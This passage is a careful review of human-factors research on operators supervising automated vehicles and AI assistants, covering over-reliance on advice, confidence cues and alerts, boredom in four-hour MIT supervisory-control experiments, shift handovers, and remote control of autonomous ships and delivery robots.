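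In the first scenario, the engine was producing too little power, so the right decision was not to take off. Every pilot with the question-answering assistant took off and crashed, while 80% of those with the alerts avoided the accident. In the second scenario, nine of the eleven pilots with the question-answering assistant didn't use it. The two who did received wrong advice about the flaps and crashed. All the pilots with the alerts reached a safe height.

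Arnold and his coauthors say the wrong advice contributed to the two crashes, partly because it confirmed what many pilots already believed about flaps. But the reported percentages imply that five of the nine pilots who ignored the assistant also crashed, so the two might have crashed without the advice. The better results with alerts don't show that alerts work better than conversation in general, because the alerting system used live flight data and information about similar accidents.

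An operator can question a doubtful answer but may still accept it when it is wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a chatbot's responses. The people who relied on it most sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information. If an operator asks "Are you sure the battery is at 48%?", the assistant may read the same faulty record again. Checking a different source, such as the power drawn by the thrusters, would be a better test.

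### Do the proposed remedies work?

One proposal is for the assistant to state its confidence, for example "80% sure the vehicle can finish its survey". This helps only if the figure tends to be lower when the assistant is wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested 23 expert quiz players working with AI agents. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's stated confidence predicted which answer was right little better than chance. A battery forecast may be easier to get right, because designers can check thousands of earlier forecasts against what happened. Even so, Bogg's results suggest that people can know advice is uncertain without knowing which advice to reject.

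Links to the underlying data let the operator check a claim, but people may treat the presence of a link as proof. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. In Rejc's experiment, some people followed wrong instructions even with the correct page in view. The summary of earlier work in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. A link to one time-stamped battery reading meets that condition better than a link to the full mission log.

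Asking the operator for a forecast before showing the assistant's own has better support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, over-reliance falls when people have to decide before they see an AI's recommendation. An underwater assistant could ask "Will vehicle 1 have enough charge to finish its survey?" before giving its forecast. The operator would have to look up the battery level, compare it with the remaining work and commit to an answer. If the two forecasts differed, the operator would know something needed checking.

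The evidence comes from people making decisions with AI advice rather than supervising vehicles. The method would also take six minutes of every hour if an operator answered two 30-second questions an hour about each of six vehicles. Operators should not have to answer a question before learning about an emergency such as a flooding hull.

A confidence figure or a link can't help operators notice a fault the assistant never mentions. Prediction questions might, if they came at unpredictable times and covered things the assistant hadn't reported. Expecting more questions gives people a reason to keep watching, which is a problem in a SAGAT study but could be useful here. Researchers would still need to test this with faults the assistant misses.

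### When relying on the assistant makes sense

Bogg suggests that his participants' dependence on the software may have been good teamwork rather than a failure. They treated it as a lookout and adviser, and a ship's captain isn't expected to duplicate the lookout's work. While the software was reliable, their scores were about the same in all three conditions.

People accept bad advice less readily than the term "automation bias" might suggest. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. But the experiment with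 cadets tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a problem that the system had missed.

Experienced operators may also be able to judge each machine separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulation in which fighter pilots monitored four drones. When one was unreliable, they largely kept their trust in the others. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that sharing an automated car's view of its surroundings made drivers switch the automation off less often, without delaying their response when they had to take over. This greater reliance may still have affected their awareness.

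Whether it makes sense to rely on the assistant depends partly on how well the operator would do alone. In NASA's study, only two of ten pilots acted on a failing battery without the assistant. At that rate, an operator working alone would deal with 20 of 100 such faults. If an assistant announced 95 of them and the operator responded to every alert but did no checking, the total would rise to 95. Constant checking would catch about one of the five missed faults and take attention from everything else. For an operator who could catch 90 of the 100 alone, checking would raise the total from 95 to between 99 and 100.

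These figures weight all faults equally. If the five that the assistant misses include the one that floods the hull, even an operator who catches little else would do well to check the hull sensors occasionally. Reliance also does harm in the longer term if operators lose the skill to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this happens to people who oversee AI agents, though theirs is a position paper rather than an experiment.

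An operator can therefore reasonably rely on an assistant to monitor the battery if it detects problems much more reliably than they do and a missed fault would still leave time to recover the vehicle. The operator also needs to know when the assistant has stopped working, for example because the link has dropped.

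## Do updates and alerts keep operators informed over missions lasting hours?

An operator may leave the battery to an assistant for a whole shift. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, operators of the US Air Force's Predator drone could work for up to 12 hours at a stretch and spent most of that time watching and waiting. Gao notes in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* that people may have to be present even when they have very little to do, because regulations require it or the automation can't cope with everything.

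The experiments that measured awareness with a conversational interface used trials much shorter than several hours, and Robb and colleagues sped up their mission. An operator who reads a message in the tenth minute may not read a similar one in the third hour, after dozens of others have needed no action.

Two four-hour experiments at MIT are better evidence about long missions. The first used a chat box to question people about the mission, and the second used sounds to draw their attention back to the screen, but neither tested a conversational interface.

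### Four hours with little to do

In the first experiment, described in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched an area for targets, followed them and destroyed the hostile ones. The participant chose where to search, identified each target and approved any strike, while the software assigned tasks to the vehicles. The software also proposed a new plan for review every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the participant's group.

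Hart made the mission slow on purpose. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and one of the four targets became possible to find at the start of each hour, so nobody could find them all early. Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three, each with a separate mission, but software failures left complete data for only 30. Participants sat in a mock control room with snacks, internet access, their phones and books, and each other for company. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

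The mission required less than 2% of people's time, or about four and a half minutes. They spent 11.4% of the session, or about 27 minutes, using the controls because they added search areas and asked for new plans when they didn't have to. The time they spent was about the same in all three groups, so the experiment can't show whether a prompt every 10 minutes keeps people more involved than one every 30.

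The researchers filmed the participants and measured how much attention they paid to the mission. On average, participants gave it their full attention for 34% of the session. For another 22% they watched the screen while doing something else, such as eating. They were distracted for the remaining 44%, or about an hour and three-quarters, mostly by reading, browsing the internet or using their phones. The share of time spent distracted ranged from 7% to 79% across individuals. Full attention fell between the first hour and the third, then levelled off.

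These figures describe where people were looking, not what they knew. Someone reading a novel may have checked every vehicle a minute ago.

### What the inattention cost

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports on the same experiment, but its result for reaction times is ambiguous. According to the abstract, reaction times to events generated by the system "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did people's ability to keep their attention on the task. Taken literally, this means that people reacted faster while paying less attention, which is possible if practice made up for boredom. But the sentence pairs the change with a decline in attention, so it may mean that reactions got worse, as one would expect when attention fades. The abstract is therefore poor evidence on whether people reacted faster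 or slower over time.

Hart compared reaction times between people, not between hours. People with more required work took longer to answer questions in the chat box (a correlation of 0.50) and to set up the searches that a simulated command centre requested (0.44). Some of this correlation may result from how required work was measured, because it included the time people spent on each task, so slow workers counted as busier.

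Five of the 30 participants destroyed neither of the two hostile targets, while more than a third destroyed both. People who gave the mission their full attention for more of the time tended to score higher, but the correlation of 0.37 fell just short of the usual standard of significance. When Hart grouped participants by how well they had dealt with hostile targets, the best group was distracted 41% of the time, the middle group 45% and the worst group 56%.

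Watching helped in a task that the software was supposed to handle alone. Once a participant had identified a target, the vehicles followed it automatically, but they lost it about once per participant on average. In Hart's statistical model, an extra ten percentage points of full attention was associated with 1.3 points more time on target. An extra ten points of time at the controls was associated with 6.4 points less, apparently because people's changes interrupted the automatic tracking. These are rough estimates, since the model explained less than a fifth of the variation between participants. They suggest that a supervisor can help by watching closely and leaving the controls alone, although this is hard to do for four hours.

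The chat questions measured awareness by asking about the state of the mission. People who used the controls more found and destroyed targets sooner but answered fewer of these questions correctly (a correlation of −0.50). Hart was surprised that awareness suffered when even the busiest people had so much spare time. The simulation kept running during the questions, so the measure resembles SPAM more than SAGAT, and someone absorbed in planning a search may simply have answered hastily. The correlation also compares busy people with less busy ones over the whole session, so it doesn't show whether anyone knew less in the fourth hour than in the first.

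Hart also compared the scores with those from an earlier experiment in which people were busy 30% to 70% of the time. The four-hour mission produced both the best and the worst scores, and Hart concluded that having little to do doesn't necessarily harm performance. But the earlier sessions lasted ten minutes, with ten targets and vehicles that moved ten times as fast, so the two experiments differed in much more than workload.

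### Can distraction help?

The top performer was a 19-year-old student who hardly spoke and gave the mission her full attention 75% of the time. The runner-up scored only about 1% worse, but spent roughly two hours arguing about politics with another participant, much of that time with his back to the screen. He turned round to check his mission about once every 86 seconds. The woman he was arguing with, who was not among the top performers, used those moments to look at a project on her laptop instead of checking her own vehicles.

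Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim in MIT News that operators performed better "with a little distraction". The researchers didn't assign some participants to take breaks and others to keep watching, and across the whole sample more distraction was, if anything, associated with worse results. The eight best performers were distracted 41% of the time, close to the average for all participants.

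Two of those eight were distracted for about 70% of the session. They may have switched attention skilfully, but the mission also had only four targets to find and two to destroy, so someone could ignore most of the session and still be looking at the right moments. An operator who is distracted that much might miss a slow leak that develops in the vehicle during the second hour.

How often an operator needs to look also depends on the machine. A glance every 86 seconds is more than enough for an underwater vehicle that reports every five minutes, because most glances would show nothing new, whereas a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.2 kilometres between glances.

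### Chimes on a timer

If regular glances were enough for the runner-up, perhaps software could prompt other people to look regularly too. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this in 2012 with nine MIT students, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each student worked two four-hour sessions on different days, one with sound alerts and one without, in an order that varied between students. They again supervised four vehicles, this time with six targets, three of them hostile.

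Each alert consisted of four chimes like a doorbell and lasted about three seconds. Students wore wireless headphones so they would hear it anywhere in the room. The number of alerts rose and fell in a regular cycle over the four hours, to encourage students to alternate between watching and resting. The researchers fixed the schedule in advance, so an alert didn't mean anything had happened to a vehicle or that the student had stopped watching.

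The alerts did not significantly change students' scores, how much they used the controls or how they divided their attention. Scores were, if anything, lower with the alerts. Some students said the chimes confused them, because they had been working on the mission for some time and couldn't see why they were getting a reminder to pay attention.

The students had also left the alerts little to improve. They were far more attentive than the people in the first experiment:

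| | First experiment, Hart | Follow-up, Mkrtchyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People with complete data | 30 | 9 |
| Four-hour sessions each | 1 | 2 |
| Time the mission required | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Time spent using the controls | 11.4% | 14.6% |
| Full attention | 34% | 64% |
| Divided attention | 22% | 24% |
| Distracted | 44% | 12% |

Mkrtchyan and colleagues point out that most of their students scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored. The pay may also have helped keep their attention, since they earned $400 for two sessions, compared with $125 for the single session in the first experiment. Whatever the reason, the students were already looking at the screen, so reminders to look at it couldn't help much.

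The researchers did see signs of a benefit in the least attentive student, who was distracted for 31% of his session with alerts. He was the only one of the nine who paid significantly more attention when alerts were more frequent. He also scored above the group's average in the session with alerts and below it in the one without. The researchers concluded that timed alerts can help people who are often distracted, but may not suit people who can stay focused on the task.

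One person is weak evidence for this, and his own score was lower with the alerts than without them. He looked better with them only relative to the other students, whose scores had also dropped. The session with alerts was also his first, so he had less practice. The correlation with his attention could be a coincidence, since nine tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive have about a 37% chance of producing at least one.

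Mkrtchyan and colleagues based the idea for the schedule on a single person, the runner-up in the first experiment. They wrote that he had been distracted 45% of the time, but Hart's thesis gives 37% for distraction and 45% for full attention, so they probably swapped the two figures.

The study reports no measure of situation awareness. A chime might make someone look up without helping them understand what they see, and they might look down again within seconds. An update such as "Vehicle 2 has finished its search and is waiting for a new area" could get their attention just as well and would also tell them what to look for. These experiments don't show whether such an update would work better than a chime in the third hour.

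Alerts could also depend on what the operator is doing. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest basing them on how people have been using the interface or on the state of the mission. For autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues similarly propose software that estimates an operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains and when. This should spare attentive operators needless alerts. But an operator who is watching closely may touch nothing for an hour, and the tracking results suggest that this is sometimes the right thing to do. Software that judged attention by mouse clicks would then interrupt someone who was already paying attention.

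Another approach is to choose people who cope well with boredom. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the first experiment. In the follow-up, no personality trait correlated strongly with performance, although conscientious students did slightly better in the session without alerts. The best and worst performers among the nine students were equally prone to boredom, but the sample is too small to establish whether personality predicts performance.

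### Conversation over a whole shift

None of the experiments described so far had operators use a conversational interface for a full shift or for repeated missions over several weeks. It is therefore unclear whether such an interface keeps people informed for that long, and there are reasons to expect the short tests to be a poor guide to longer use.

People adjust to a task once they know it. In the follow-up, students gave the mission less of their full attention in the second session than in the first. Several said they no longer needed to watch as much to feel that the mission was going well. Operators would probably adjust to an assistant too. After 20 missions in which it reported every problem, an operator could reasonably decide to stop checking the map. A participant in a first 15-minute trial has had no chance to learn to rely on the assistant in this way.

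Longer missions also produce more messages. Six vehicles that each send 20 messages an hour would produce 960 in an eight-hour shift. An operator who wants to know whether vehicle 5 has been slow all day would have to search a long log or ask the software, and a wrong answer would be harder to spot than one about the last ten minutes. But a conversational interface may also be most useful on long missions, because nobody remembers every event from six hours ago, and asking "When did vehicle 5 first slow down?" is quicker than scrolling.

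A suitable test could borrow the follow-up's design. Each operator would work two four-hour missions with the same displays, but only one mission would include the chat window. Comparing SAGAT scores from the first and last hours would show whether awareness fell more slowly with the chat, and an unannounced fault near the end would show whether operators were still monitoring. Some operators could answer questions only in the final hour, in case hourly questions kept the others alert.

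### Briefing the next operator

Lawrence Spinetta, a former commander of a Predator squadron, told MIT News that a crew's task may be to watch one location for days, weeks or even months. No shift lasts that long, so one operator eventually has to pass their knowledge of the situation to another. The MIT experiments don't cover such handovers, because every participant stayed with the same mission from beginning to end.

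An incoming operator can read most of the facts from the displays, such as a battery level of 48% in the status table. The table won't show that the outgoing operator has been worried about the battery since noon, suspects a current rather than a faulty cell, and plans to recall the vehicle at 16:00 if the drain hasn't slowed. These judgements are comprehension and projection, and the incoming operator won't learn them unless the outgoing operator writes them down or says them aloud.

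A conversational interface could help by summarising the last eight hours and answering questions about them, but a newcomer doesn't yet know what to ask. The summary would also cover only what the software had recorded, so it would omit the plan for 16:00 if the previous operator had told nobody about it.

As a simple safeguard, the incoming operator could describe each vehicle's situation in their own words, including what they expect in the next hour, while the outgoing operator is still there to correct them. This might also reveal that the outgoing operator had lost track of the situation some time earlier.

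### Shore control of ships

In research on autonomous ships, "handover" usually means the moment when software passes control to a person. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has been drafting a non-mandatory code that deals with such handovers, and planned to adopt it in May 2026.

The draft described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) requires that a ship's system be able to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for. If the ship goes beyond its limits, it must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and the operator. The operator must be able to override the navigation software at any time and take control immediately. The software may not change the voyage plan without approval.

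The provisions they quote specify what the ship must do, but don't specify how well informed the operator must be when the alert arrives. That depends partly on the operator's role, and Zhang and colleagues describe two roles in remote supervision. A backup operator follows the navigation information throughout and decides whether to take over. A passive operator stands by until the system asks for help, and so may have to work out the whole situation after the alert. In their review, unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

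Operators also need time to take control, even when the software lets them do so immediately. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments with automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. In a survey about conventional merchant ships, estimates of the time needed to respond and regain awareness ran to minutes, including the walk to the controls. A ship at 12 knots covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in three minutes.

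Most remote operation centres now assign one operator to each vessel, though the industry expects one person or a small team to supervise many. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. They summarise a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues in which operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. Performance also depended on whether operators had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and it was worse without decision support.

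One proposed system gives the operator more time. When a fast monitor detects something unusual, a model that interprets images and text receives the camera view, on which the software has drawn several short routes over open water. The model selects one cautious route or has the vessel hold its position, and gives a brief reason. The vessel follows that choice until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears.

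This approach is meant for hazards whose meaning matters more than their shape, such as a flag showing that divers are in the water. The tests covered 40 harbour scenes and a live run on the water. Models that replied in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. The live run involved a single vessel, so it doesn't show whether an operator responsible for five would use the extra time to understand the problem or to deal with another vessel.

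In a 2024 simulator study, Hodne and colleagues tested a conversational interface for VHF radio, which ships use to talk to each other and to the shore. Participants trusted it less than a human officer, and the researchers argued that operators on shore should continue to oversee it.

### Delivery robots

Remote operators also supervise the robots that deliver food and parcels along pavements. According to *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), operators in established fleets either watch several camera feeds continuously for long periods or leave the robots alone except when responding to alerts.

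Operators who watch continuously can become bored, as participants did in the MIT experiments. Responding to alerts avoids much of this boredom, but each alert may concern a robot that the operator hasn't checked all day. If the message is only "Robot 14 needs help", the operator has to find out where the robot is, what it was trying to do and why it stopped. "Robot 14 has waited two minutes at a blocked crossing and can't find another route" provides most of this information. A few seconds of video from before the robot stopped could also show whether the obstacle is likely to move, but neither the message nor the video covers the other robots.

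When people do watch several feeds, a robot doing something harmless but eye-catching can draw attention away from one in trouble. Zhou and colleagues built a tool to learn what draws a particular operator's gaze. It tracks the operator's eyes during recordings of two robots at work, then replays some of the moments when their gaze shifted and prompts them to explain why. Designers could use the answers to make routine movements less conspicuous for that operator. However, the tool takes its examples only from the last five minutes of each viewing session, so its findings may not hold for the same operator several hours into a shift.
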